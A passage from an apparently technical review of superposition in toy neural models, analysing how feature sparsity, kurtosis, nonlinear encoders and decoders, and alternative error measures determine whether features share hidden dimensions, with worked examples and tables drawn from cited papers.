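because the variance of x² is E[x⁴] − E[x²]², or (κ − 1) times the squared variance of x. For a sparse sign κ is 1/p, so the error grows as the feature gets rarer.

| Activation probability p | Average firings in 10,000 examples | Relative error of the variance | Examples needed for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (same kurtosis as a Gaussian) | 3,333 | 1.4% | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3% | 90,000 |
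| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 990,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32% | about 10 million |

An error of 32% is enough to swap features of similar rank. A model with one dimension can keep only one of two sparse signs. If both have p = 0.001 and their importances are 1 and 0.7, it should keep the first. In 10,000 examples each feature fires about ten times, and each firing adds 0.1 to its estimated variance. If the first fires 8 times and the second 12 times, their products of importance and estimated variance are 0.8 and 0.84, so the model keeps the second. Such a swap happens in about 22% of data sets of this size at p = 0.001, and practically never at p = 0.1.

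Unlike the error in estimated variances, the standard error of an estimated covariance does not depend on sparsity. For two independent sparse signs, the average of x_i²x_j² is 1 at every p, so the standard error of their covariance is 1/√N, or 0.01 here. With three equal features and two dimensions, shared and dedicated codes both minimize the exact loss, but sampling error can break the tie. In a sample with p = 0.001, the estimated variances differ widely while the covariances are nearly always close to zero, so the model usually drops whichever feature fired least. At p = 1, the estimated variances are all exactly 1 if the mean is known, so small chance covariances determine the code, which is generally shared. Sparsity therefore makes a linear model less likely to share dimensions in this case, the opposite of its usual effect on a ReLU model.

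Kurtosis also appears in general results on PCA. *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues* (2017) relates the error in an estimated principal direction to the kurtosis of the data along that direction, and finds that the directions are easier to identify when the distribution's tails decay quickly. In *A Geometric Analysis of PCA* (2025), the extra reconstruction error from using a sample depends on a set of fourth moments.

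Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, studied the same mismatch in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. With a linear denoiser, the result depends only on the mean and covariance of the training set. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, the examples do not vary in some directions, and the model does much worse on new data than on its training data. When there are more examples than dimensions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about d/(4N) per dimension, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of training examples.

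That figure hardly depends on the covariance matrix, but Merger and Goldt assume Gaussian data, which fixes the kurtosis κ at 3. For independent sparse signs and large N, the corresponding divergence from a Gaussian with the true covariance is about (d + κ)/(4N). With d = 100 features and p = 0.001, this is about eleven times the Gaussian value.

### Small batches

A toy experiment can draw a small batch of new examples for every step without running out of data. The gradient from each batch is correct on average but noisy. For a single sparse sign with weight w, the gradient from one example is −4x²w(1 − w²), so the average gradient over a batch of size B has a relative error of √((κ − 1)/B).

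With B = 128 and p = 0.001, the noise is 2.8 times as large as the average gradient. The feature doesn't fire in about 88% of batches, so the model learns nothing about it from them. A batch in which it fires once produces a gradient almost eight times the average.

These bursts limit the learning rate. Near the solution w = 1, the squared error in the weight shrinks on average only if the learning rate is below

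0.25 / (1 + (κ − 1)/B).

The limit on step size is 0.25 with exact averages but 0.028 in this example. Training on the sparse feature therefore requires steps about nine times smaller, even though the feature has the same variance as a dense one. Larger batches raise the limit, which reaches 0.23 at B = 10,000.

Published analyses of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches, also contain fourth moments. *Unlocking optimal batch size schedules using continuous-time control and perturbation theory* (2023) requires the kurtosis of the input even for linear regression with a single weight. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that one of the noisy-input problems it studies can still be solved when the data are not Gaussian, if the fourth moments exist and have a suitable form.

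Training on batches does not change the linear model's target. The batch gradients average to the exact gradient, so the noise fades if the learning rate falls slowly enough.

### Replacing data with Gaussian stand-ins

If a model responds only to means and covariances, replacing its training data with Gaussian samples that have the same means and covariances should not change what it learns. Levine and Weiss (2026) tested this idea with linear denoisers in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They built two sets of points in the plane with equal means and covariances, one with two clusters and one with three. In theory, a linear denoiser trained on either set generates the same Gaussian cloud, and their trained models generated matching clouds.

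They then trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, and generated a Gaussian data set with the same mean and covariance as the photographs. A second linear denoiser, trained only on the generated images, produced pictures very similar to the first one's when both started from the same noise. They compared the pictures by eye, so this is only a rough check on the theory.

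Earlier experiments of this kind used nonlinear networks. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to sort synthetic 28 × 28-pixel images into two classes. Nearby pixels were correlated in both classes, but the correlations extended about twice as far in one class as in the other. A saturating function gave the images sharp edges. The network reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its neurons became localised, each responding only to a small patch of the image.

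Next, they drew Gaussian images with the same covariance for each class. These images looked blurry. The same network was only slightly less accurate on them, but no neuron became localised. Instead, the weights spread over the whole image in wave patterns. A nonlinear network can therefore learn different features from datasets with equal covariances.

A purely linear network would not have learned to sort either set of images. Both classes have mean zero, which means the inputs are uncorrelated with the label, so the best linear output is a constant.

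The sharp-edged images were not sparse. Their pixels cluster near two extreme values, which gives them a kurtosis below the Gaussian value of 3. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) varied the kurtosis above and below that value and trained a single ReLU neuron from 30 starting points at each setting. The neuron became localised when the kurtosis was clearly below 3 and did not when it was above. High kurtosis, which very sparse features have, therefore prevents localisation. But kurtosis alone does not determine whether the neuron becomes localised. Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the neuron learns wave patterns from any data whose density has elliptical contours, even when the kurtosis is infinite.

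In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a ResNet18, a common image classifier, on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They also trained it on three stand-ins for those photographs, and always tested it on real ones.

| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
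|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | These and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order structure more accurately | About 2,000 |

So even a deep nonlinear network relies mainly on means and covariances at first. The match is approximate, partly because the Gaussian pixels had to be clipped to the permitted brightness range. Refinetti and colleagues saw the same order of learning in four other architectures and in a ResNet18 pretrained on another image dataset. This order was less clear on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The deeper networks departed from the Gaussian version very early on that dataset.

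They also studied a single neuron with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes the output between 0 and 1. The neuron's boundary between two classes is always a straight line, but the boundary's direction came to depend on fourth-order statistics. This can happen because the sigmoid is applied before the squared error, so the loss is no longer quadratic in the inputs. A model with a straight boundary is therefore not necessarily purely linear in the sense that matters here.

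Later work supports this order of learning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested partly trained networks on synthetic data that matched only the low-order statistics of the real data. The networks did well on this data early in training but lost that ability later. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units to tell Gaussian inputs from inputs with adjustable skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis. They tested it on those inputs and on Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. The network used means and covariances first, and later used the higher moments as well. Adjusting the skewness and kurtosis also changes the variance, so comparing the two test sets within a setting is safer than comparing different settings.

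Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, tested whether models could distinguish two classes of data that both had mean zero and identity covariance. One class was Gaussian, and the other differed from it only in the shape of its distribution along one hidden direction. Because the means and covariances matched, PCA and linear networks could not tell the classes apart with any amount of data. Two-layer nonlinear networks learned to do so with a number of examples that grew as the square of the dimension. With that much data, a nonlinear model with a fixed random first layer did no better than guessing.

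## Where a nonlinearity lets sparsity count

The argument from means and covariances requires the reconstruction to be an affine function of the input. A single nonlinear step can violate this assumption, but how much sparsity then matters depends on where the step is. A ReLU at the output makes sparse features far easier to compress than dense ones, while a nonlinear encoder followed by a linear decoder can reconstruct sparse and dense data with almost the same error.

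### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

The ReLU output model computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). A ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, so the average squared error no longer reduces to a formula in Σ. Elhage and colleagues instead sort the inputs by how many features are active:

L = P_0 L_0 + P_1 L_1 + … + P_n L_n,

where P_k is the probability that exactly k features are active and L_k is the average loss on those inputs.

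If no feature is active, output i is ReLU(b_i), so L_0 is the sum over i of I_i ReLU(b_i)². Only positive biases add to this loss.

If only feature i is active, with the value 1, its own output is ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i). Every other output j should be 0 but is ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j). Adding up over all choices of i gives

the sum of I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² over all i, plus the sum of I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

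Without the ReLUs and biases, these are the same two sums as in the linear model's loss. The linear model squares each overlap, so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.5. With a ReLU and zero bias, the negative overlap adds nothing, because it produces a negative output, which the ReLU replaces with the correct value, 0. So on inputs with one active feature, a second feature can share an occupied dimension without the interference that canceled its benefit in the linear model.

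Three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise overlaps of −1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that a tied ReLU decoder recovers any single active feature exactly from this code, whatever its size, provided that features are never negative. If all three are active with equal values, they cancel, and the error grows without limit as that value increases.

Positive overlaps still produce false outputs, but a negative bias can remove small ones. At an activation probability of 0.05, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, 72 degrees apart. With directions of length 1, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81. A feature with the value 1 therefore produces a false output of 0.31 for each neighbour. Raising the squared length to 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45 brings those false outputs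 to 0 and keeps the correct output at 1. However, this distorts weaker activations, so a feature with the value 0.5 gives an output of only 0.28. The trained models used a slight negative bias, which leaves some false output but causes less distortion.

How much the single-feature inputs matter depends on the number of features as well as on p.

| Number of features, at p = 0.01 | None active | One active | Two or more active |
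|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 99.95% |

Elhage and colleagues let the sparsity approach 1 for a fixed number of features, so that L_0 and L_1 dominate. With a thousand features at p = 0.01, about ten are active on a typical input and L_1 hardly contributes. The analysis can still apply in that case if the features split into small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, as they often did in the trained models. Features in different groups don't interfere, so only the number of active features within one group matters.

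### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the encoder is the antipodal pair, h = x_1 − x_2. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2, which is correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, h is 0 and the decoder returns 0 for each, for a squared error of 2. Both are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

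A dedicated code stores feature 1 exactly and drops feature 2. If it outputs 0 for the dropped feature, its error is p. With a bias, it can output the mean instead, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). This is the fairer comparison because the model includes a bias. The best linear readout of the shared code explains half of each feature's variance at every p, so its total error is also p(1 − p).

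| p | Shared code, ReLU decoder | Dedicated code, outputs 0 | Dedicated code, outputs the mean | Shared code, best linear readout | R² per feature with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |

Sharing beats a dedicated code that outputs 0 when p < 1/2, but it beats one that outputs the mean only when p < 1/3. Above p = 1/3, this ReLU decoder is worse than the best linear readout of the same hidden value because features are active together too often.

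At p = 0.01, the shared code's error is about a fiftieth of the dedicated code's. The chance that both features are active, p², now determines the loss, in line with the intuition about rare overlaps.

The triangle behaves similarly. For three on-off features with unit directions and no bias, two active features give an error of 1/2 and three give 3, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Dropping one feature and outputting its mean again gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two averages are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the triangle's is about 65 times smaller.

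Sparsity is not the only route to sharing once the decoder is nonlinear. The best decoder of any kind for the antipodal pair would output, at h = 0, the probability that both features are active given that h = 0. Its error is

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which equals p(1 − p) at p = 1/2 and is lower at every other p strictly between 0 and 1. It is as low at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01, since features that are almost always present are rarely absent together. A different encoder does better still. With h = x_1 + x_2/2, the four possible inputs give four different hidden values, and a lookup table recovers both features without error at every p. A ReLU decoder needs sparse features because it is a weak decoder.

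### Importance and sparsity together

Elhage and colleagues mapped how importance and sparsity determine whether two features share one dimension. They fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten ReLU models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the losses of the three fixed codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

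The boundary between these codes is easy to work out for their data, where active values are uniform between 0 and 1. With the antipodal pair, the error on each feature is the smaller of the two values when both are active, and 0 otherwise. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, where I is the importance of the second feature. Dropping that feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing is better when

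p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

When the features are equally important, the limit is 4/7, or about 0.57. For I = 0.1 it is 0.16, so a less important feature must be sparser before it is worth storing. In the linear model, the only boundary is at I = 1, regardless of p.

The loss curves of the fixed codes cross at an angle, so the best code changes abruptly as p falls. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a first-order phase change. The trained models showed similar regions with some blurring. McGrath's exact solution for models without a bias may explain the blurring, because over part of the range the best weights change continuously from one kind of code to another.

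### Many active features at once

For large models, Cowsik and colleagues use a statistical description instead of sorting by the number of active features. In this description, all features are alike, the encoder and decoder may have different weights, and the number of features n is large. The compression rate r = m/n is the number of hidden dimensions per feature.

Each output then receives its own feature plus interference from thousands of others. In the trained models no few features dominated this sum, so it behaved like Gaussian noise. If the matrix returns every feature at full strength, the variance of the noise is at least

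(p/3 − p²/4) × (1/r − 1).

This is the same lower bound as for the linear model, since the factor in front is the variance of a toy feature. The ReLU changes how much of the interference reaching the outputs ends up in the loss, but it does not reduce that interference.

Each feature is absent on a fraction 1 − p of inputs, and on those inputs a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes nearly all the noise. On the remaining fraction p, the noise stays in the output and distorts the active feature's value. The noise variance is roughly p/(3r) for sparse features and a small r, so the loss per feature is of order p × p/r = p²/r. Cowsik and colleagues derive this scaling for p much smaller than r, up to logarithmic factors. The best linear model's loss per feature is (1 − r)(p/3 − p²/4), which is of order p. Making the features ten times rarer therefore lowers the linear loss by a factor of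 about 10 and the ReLU loss by a factor approaching 100.

One of their trained models, with 512 features active 4.5% of the time, combined both parts of the method. The diagonal entries of its end-to-end matrix were close to 1.29 and its biases were close to −0.18, so it amplified each feature and then subtracted a constant, much like the pentagon with longer directions.

No other function that acts on each output separately, or that only selects which outputs to keep, can improve on the p²/r scaling by more than logarithmic factors. Each output is the sum of the feature's value and the noise, so such a function can usually detect that a feature is active but cannot remove the noise from its value. Compressed-sensing algorithms, which search for the sparsest input consistent with the whole hidden vector, can recover sparse inputs exactly under suitable conditions.

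### Kurtosis in a quadratic model

The ReLU results mix the effect of sparsity with changes in variance, because toy features vary less as they get rarer. Scherlis and colleagues avoid this in a model with a simpler nonlinearity. Their features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 at every level of sparsity. The task is to compute a single number,

y = u_1 x_1² + u_2 x_2² + … + u_n x_n²,

where the fixed positive coefficient u_i sets how much feature i matters. The model squares each of its m hidden values, adds up the squares and adds a bias. It therefore performs a computation and does not reconstruct its input, but it faces a similar shortage of dimensions.

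Its output is xᵀGx + b, with G = WᵀW. The error is a weighted sum of the products x_i x_j, with weights G_ij − u_i when i = j and G_ij otherwise. The best bias removes the mean of this error, so the loss is its variance. For independent features with mean 0, different products are uncorrelated. Each square x_i² has variance κ − 1, and each product of two different features has variance 1. The loss is therefore

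L = (κ − 1) × the sum of (|W_i|² − u_i)² over all i, plus 2 × the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If every u_i is 1, these are the same two sums as in the linear loss for features of variance 1 and importance 1. The linear loss weights them equally at every sparsity, but in the quadratic loss the kurtosis κ affects only the weight on the sum that measures how well the model represents each feature. At κ = 3, the Gaussian value, both sums have weight 2, so the quadratic loss is twice the linear loss. Above 3, representing a feature badly adds more to the loss relative to interference, so sharing becomes worthwhile.

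The covariance argument in effect applies to the products x_i x_j instead of the features. The covariances of these products are fourth-order averages of the features, and sparsity changes them even when Σ stays fixed. Sparsity favours sharing here because it raises the variance of the squares the model has to compute, while the interference term has the same weight at every p.

For two equally important features in one dimension, a dedicated code has a loss of κ − 1. The best shared code gives both features a squared length of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) and has a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing is therefore better when κ is above a threshold of 3. For sparse signs, κ = 1/p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, the dedicated code's loss is 99 and the shared code's is 3.92.

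With unequal coefficients, Scherlis and colleagues find three groups. The model ignores the least important features, gives the most important a dimension each, and lets those in between share. The middle group can exist only for κ above 3. For six features in three dimensions, five of them with coefficient 1, their formulas give these limits for the sixth:

| Activation probability of sparse signs | Kurtosis κ | Ignored if its coefficient is below | Own dimension if its coefficient is above |
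|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.033 | 2.43 |

When κ is below 3, the model keeps the m features with the largest coefficients, just as a linear model keeps those with the largest product of importance and variance. When κ = 3 and the coefficients are equal, the model can divide its dimensions among the features in any way without changing the best loss.

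The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic task. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their model with ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) in place of the square, and ran the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues with all three functions. Their own model behaved similarly with each function. At mild sparsity, it switched sharply between ignoring a feature and giving it a whole dimension, and at higher sparsity there was a region where features shared dimensions. The reconstruction model differed in detail, with features taking up almost exactly half a dimension each over a wide range of settings, probably as antipodal pairs.

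### Raising the outputs to a power

A ReLU can recover only features that are never negative. For a sparse sign, it returns 0 whenever the true value is negative. Even a feature with its own dimension therefore loses half its variance, whereas a linear decoder would reproduce it perfectly. Features that take both positive and negative values need a function that preserves the sign.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study a model with tied weights and no bias. It computes WᵀWx, then raises each entry to an odd power q, such as 3. The model is linear when q = 1. They measure the signal captured, which is the reduction in total squared error compared with always outputting 0.

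Raising outputs to a power suppresses interference because it shrinks small numbers by a larger factor than large ones. If two unit directions overlap by 0.1, one active feature with value 1 gives a false output of 0.1 in a linear model and 0.001 after cubing. The squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.000001.

Cubing also distorts the features. Rescaling the weights corrects this for sparse signs, because their nonzero values all have the same size. If the active values are Gaussian, a feature with its own dimension keeps at most 60% of its variance, so the gain has to come from storing many more features.

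With m hidden dimensions, a linear model captures signal of order pm, whether or not its features share dimensions. A power decoder also captures order pm when its feature directions are all perpendicular, but it can capture order pm^q when the directions overlap and the features are sparse enough. In this setting, improving on the linear model by more than a constant factor requires both a nonlinear decoder and overlapping directions.

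The result holds under these conditions:

- The features are independent, equally important and identically distributed, and their active values are symmetric around 0 with finite moments.
- There are more than m^q features, and m is large enough.
- The activation probability is at most m^−q, which is where the upper and lower bounds match up to constants.

With ten dimensions and a cubic decoder, the last condition requires p to be at most 0.001 and the number of features to exceed 1,000. A code that stores 1,000 features then has at most one of them active on average. For larger p, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove only that the captured signal is at least of order m × p^(1/q), which is still more than the linear model's pm. All of these orders omit constant factors that depend on q and on the distribution of values, so they don't give actual losses.

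The limit m^q comes from an algebraic identity. The qth power of a dot product of two vectors equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, whose entries are all products of q entries of the originals. A power decoder is therefore a linear decoder acting on m^q products of hidden values, and each product can contribute signal of order p at most. (Many of the products are duplicates. With m = 10 and q = 3, only 220 of the 1,000 are distinct, which affects the constant but not the order.)

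A model can reach this order by using m^q directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m. After the power and the squaring, each overlap adds about m^−q to the loss, so the total from the m^q other features stays bounded for each active feature. Without the power, the same overlaps would add up to about m^(q−1).

If we rescale the features to variance 1, their covariance is the same at every p. The best linear model then captures a total variance of m whatever p is, while the cubic model captures order m³ once p is below m^−3. Since the covariance is fixed, this change comes entirely from the nonlinearity.

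Whether training finds such codes is less certain. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner optimised cubic models numerically with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions. At small p the captured signal rose in proportion to p, in line with the theory, but the pattern at larger p was unclear. The proof's construction relies on finite-field arithmetic, and they think gradient descent is unlikely to converge to anything so structured.

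### A nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) puts the nonlinearity in the encoder instead. The encoder computes sign(Bx), so each of the m hidden values is +1 or −1, and a linear decoder reconstructs x from them.

Using the sign function prevents the encoder from becoming linear during training. A smooth function such as tanh is almost linear near 0, so a network can make its encoder weights tiny, compensate with large decoder weights, and behave much like PCA. Scaling the sign function's input by a positive number doesn't change its output, so shrinking the weights can't make the encoder linear.

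Their main data are sparse Gaussian features, which are 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1/p. Every feature has variance 1 at every p, so comparing different values of p isolates sparsity. Kögler and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many features at a fixed compression rate r below 1, gradient descent follows the same path for sparse data as for dense Gaussian data. The encoder's rows become orthonormal, and the average squared error per feature ends at

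1 − 2r/π.

This error does not depend on the activation probability. A purely linear model has an error of 1 − r, so reducing each hidden value to its sign loses about 36% of the variance that a linear encoder would capture.

The formula follows because, for a fixed encoder, the decoder is a linear regression of the features on the hidden signs, which depends only on the covariances among the signs and between signs and features. If each entry h of Bx mixes many features, h is close to a Gaussian with variance 1, and the covariance of feature j with sign(h) is about √(2/π) times the weight of feature j in h. With orthonormal rows, the signs are nearly uncorrelated and the squared encoder weights sum to m, so the variance explained is 2m/π. Dividing by n gives 2r/π per feature.

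This calculation is an approximation that improves as more features contribute to each hidden value, whereas the linear result is exact for any number of features. The covariance matrix Σ does not determine the covariance between a feature and a sign. With one feature and one hidden value, a linear model has zero error whether the feature is dense or sparse, but the sign encoder's error is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, for a dense Gaussian and 0.994 for a sparse Gaussian at p = 0.01.

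The averaging also needs many features to be active at once. Typical encoder weights are about 1/√n and active values about 1/√p, so one active feature contributes about 1/√(pn) to a hidden value. This is small only if pn, the average number of active features, is large. The theorem keeps p fixed while n grows, so pn becomes large. It has little bearing on 200 features at p = 0.001, where 82% of inputs contain no active feature. The theorem also covers only gradient descent from a random start over a limited training time, and does not rule out a better encoder.

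### When sparse signs escape the Gaussian error

For data other than sparse Gaussians, Kögler and colleagues compare two kinds of encoder. A random rotation mixes all the features, and its error approaches 1 − 2r/π for any independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. An unmixed encoder gives each hidden unit one feature and drops the rest. Its error is

1 − r(E|x|)²,

where E|x| is the average absolute value of a feature. The unmixed encoder is better if E|x| exceeds √(2/π), the value for a dense Gaussian. Sparse Gaussian features have E|x| = √(2p/π), which is never above this limit.

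For sparse signs, E|x| = √p, so the unmixed encoder's error is 1 − rp. This encoder does better only if p is above 2/π, or about 0.64.

| Activation probability p, with r = 1 | Error of the unmixed encoder | Error of the mixing encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.363 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.363 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.363 |

In simulations with 200 features, training found the better of the two encoders on both sides of the threshold. Kögler and colleagues conjecture that it always does, but their proof covers only sparse Gaussian data. Sparsity here has the opposite of its usual effect in superposition. A sign encoder stores dense signs without loss, and making them sparser raises the error until it levels off at the Gaussian value.

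Above the threshold, the error fell in steps during training. At p = 0.8, it fell quickly to the Gaussian value, stayed there for a while, and then dropped to 0.2. The plateau lasted longer as p approached 2/π. An experimenter who stopped training on the plateau would wrongly conclude that the autoencoder performs the same on these signs as on Gaussian data.

Kögler and colleagues also tested the theory on photographs of dogs from CIFAR-10. They whitened the images, then set pixels to zero at random. Whitened pixels are uncorrelated but not independent, so the images do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The trained autoencoder's error nevertheless matched 1 − 2r/π, with no benefit from the zeros. Handwritten digits from MNIST gave similar results.

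### Adding a nonlinear output function

The picture changes when a nonlinear function f follows the decoder. With a mixing encoder and many features, Kögler and colleagues show that each output before f behaves like

μx + σg, with μ = r√(2/π) and σ² = r(1 − 2r/π),

where x is the true feature and g is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best f returns the average value of x given this noisy reading. For dense Gaussian features that average is proportional to the reading, so a linear output is already the best choice and the error stays at 1 − 2r/π. For sparse features, the best f pulls small readings towards 0 and leaves large ones nearly intact.

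When the features are sparse signs with p = 0.01 and r = 1, an active feature gives a reading near +8 or −8, an absent one gives a reading near 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The three cases rarely overlap, so a suitable nonlinear f recovers the features almost perfectly, while a linear output has an error of 0.363. At r = 0.1, the separation shrinks to about 2.6 standard deviations, and f recovers the features less reliably.

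This improvement does not require different matrices. For sparse Gaussian data, training with an output function f led to the same kind of encoder and decoder as training on dense data, and the error was lower only because f used the sparsity. With sparse signs, the unmixed encoder still did better at high activation probabilities, though the threshold was now about 0.67.

In a second CIFAR-10 test, Kögler and colleagues fixed the encoder as a random rotation and trained the decoder together with a simple output function. This time the error was lower on images with randomly deleted pixels than on complete ones. Both errors agreed with the theory's predictions for a distribution fitted to the pixel values.

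More decoding layers can lower the error further. For sparse Gaussian data with 500 features and p = 0.3, a three-layer decoder modelled on an iterative recovery algorithm came close to the lowest error any decoder could achieve with a random-rotation encoder. An ordinary deep, fully connected decoder did no better than the single output function, probably because it is hard to train.

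## Linear models judged by other error measures

Squared error depends only on means and covariances, but other error measures depend on other averages, so sparsity can matter even to a purely linear model. Sparsity doesn't always favour sharing, though, since under absolute error a shared code does worse as features get rarer.

### Three powers of the error

The earlier example encoded two equally important sparse signs in one hidden dimension, using either the dedicated code (1, 0) or the scaled shared code (1, −1)/√2. Under squared error, the two codes had the same loss at every p. Both outputs of the shared code are wrong by (x_1 + x_2)/2.

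Now raise the size of each error to a power q, and let a = 1/√p be the size of an active value.

| Active features | Probability | Cost of the dedicated code | Cost of the shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 0 | 2(a/2)^q |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | a^q | 2(a/2)^q |
| Both, same sign | p²/2 | a^q | 2a^q |
| Both, opposite signs | p²/2 | a^q | 0 |

The dedicated code costs pa^q on average. The shared code costs 4(a/2)^q × p(1 − p) + p²a^q. Dividing the second by the first gives

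shared cost / dedicated cost = 2^(2−q) × (1 − p) + p.

This is 2 − p for absolute error (q = 1), 1 for squared error (q = 2), and 1/4 + 3p/4 for fourth-power error (q = 4).

| Activation probability p | Absolute error | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.2575 |

When features are active together, both codes have the same average loss, whatever q is. They differ on inputs with one active feature. The dedicated code makes one error of size a on half of those inputs and none on the other half, while the shared code makes two errors of size a/2 on all of them. Under absolute error, two errors of size a/2 add up to the same loss as one of size a, so the shared code's average loss on these inputs is twice the dedicated code's. Under fourth-power error, they add up to only an eighth as much, so the shared code's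 average loss is a quarter of the dedicated code's. The two codes have equal average loss only under squared error, so sparsity doesn't favor either code in that case.

At p = 0.01, the absolute error is 0.1 for the dedicated code and 0.199 for the shared code. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.2, so under this measure the shared code is hardly better than storing nothing.

Statisticians use absolute error because it gives less weight to rare large values than squared error does. *Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Algorithms for L1-Norm Principal Component Analysis* (2016) names sensitivity to outliers as the drawback of ordinary PCA, and minimises the sum of absolute reconstruction errors instead. A sparse sign at p = 0.01 looks much like a column of data with a few outliers.

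In this comparison, fourth-power error depends on sparsity only through the kurtosis κ. For any two independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis, the dedicated code has error κ and the shared code has error (κ + 3)/4. The ratio of shared to dedicated error is 1/4 + 3/(4κ). This ratio is 1/2 for dense Gaussian features, so the shared code can have lower error even without sparsity.

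These ratios compare two codes and don't show that either is the best available. At p = 1, for example, both have a fourth-power loss of 1, but a model with h = x_1 + 0.5x_2 that outputs h for feature 1 and 0.2h for feature 2 has a loss of about 0.91.

### Scoring one feature per input

A loss can also square the errors but count only some of them. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a model with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no activation function. Every training input had one target feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 features, the distractors, was present with a fixed probability and, when present, had a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone.

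Roe and Goldstein tested the trained model by feeding in each feature by itself and checking whether its own output was the largest of the hundred. The model got 31 features right when distractors had been present in training with probability 0.95. Without distractors, they could fairly easily get more than 50 right. The mistakes occurred where a neighbouring direction was slightly longer than the feature's own. They spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings.

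The covariance argument fails here because its second premise requires a fixed importance I_i for each feature. In this experiment, the importance depends on the input, and is 1 when feature i is the target and 0 otherwise. The average loss then contains averages of x_j x_k over only the inputs where feature i is the target, and the overall covariance matrix does not determine these.

Sparse signs show what this does to interference. Suppose the loss scores each feature only when it is active. On those inputs x_i² is 1/p, while every other feature still has an average square of 1. Such inputs are a fraction p of the total, so the loss of a tied model with equal importances is

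the sum of (1 − |W_i|²)² over all i, plus p times the sum of (W_i · W_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Interference is now multiplied by p. The intuition about rare overlaps assumes this loss. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions and p = 0.01, evenly spread directions of length 1 have a loss of 90 instead of 9,000, while giving 100 features a dimension each still results in a loss of 900.

Among inputs with the same target in the actual experiment, the error is still the square of a linear expression, so the distractors affect it only through their means and covariances. Like the toy features, the distractors have the same variance whether they are always present or absent two thirds of the time, so with the best bias they do equal harm in both cases. Removing them entirely helps because it reduces their variance to zero.

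Without distractors, the loss is too easy to satisfy. It is zero whenever the bias is zero and all hundred directions have length 1, even if they are all the same direction. In that case, the model would output the target's value for every feature, so its outputs would not distinguish between features.

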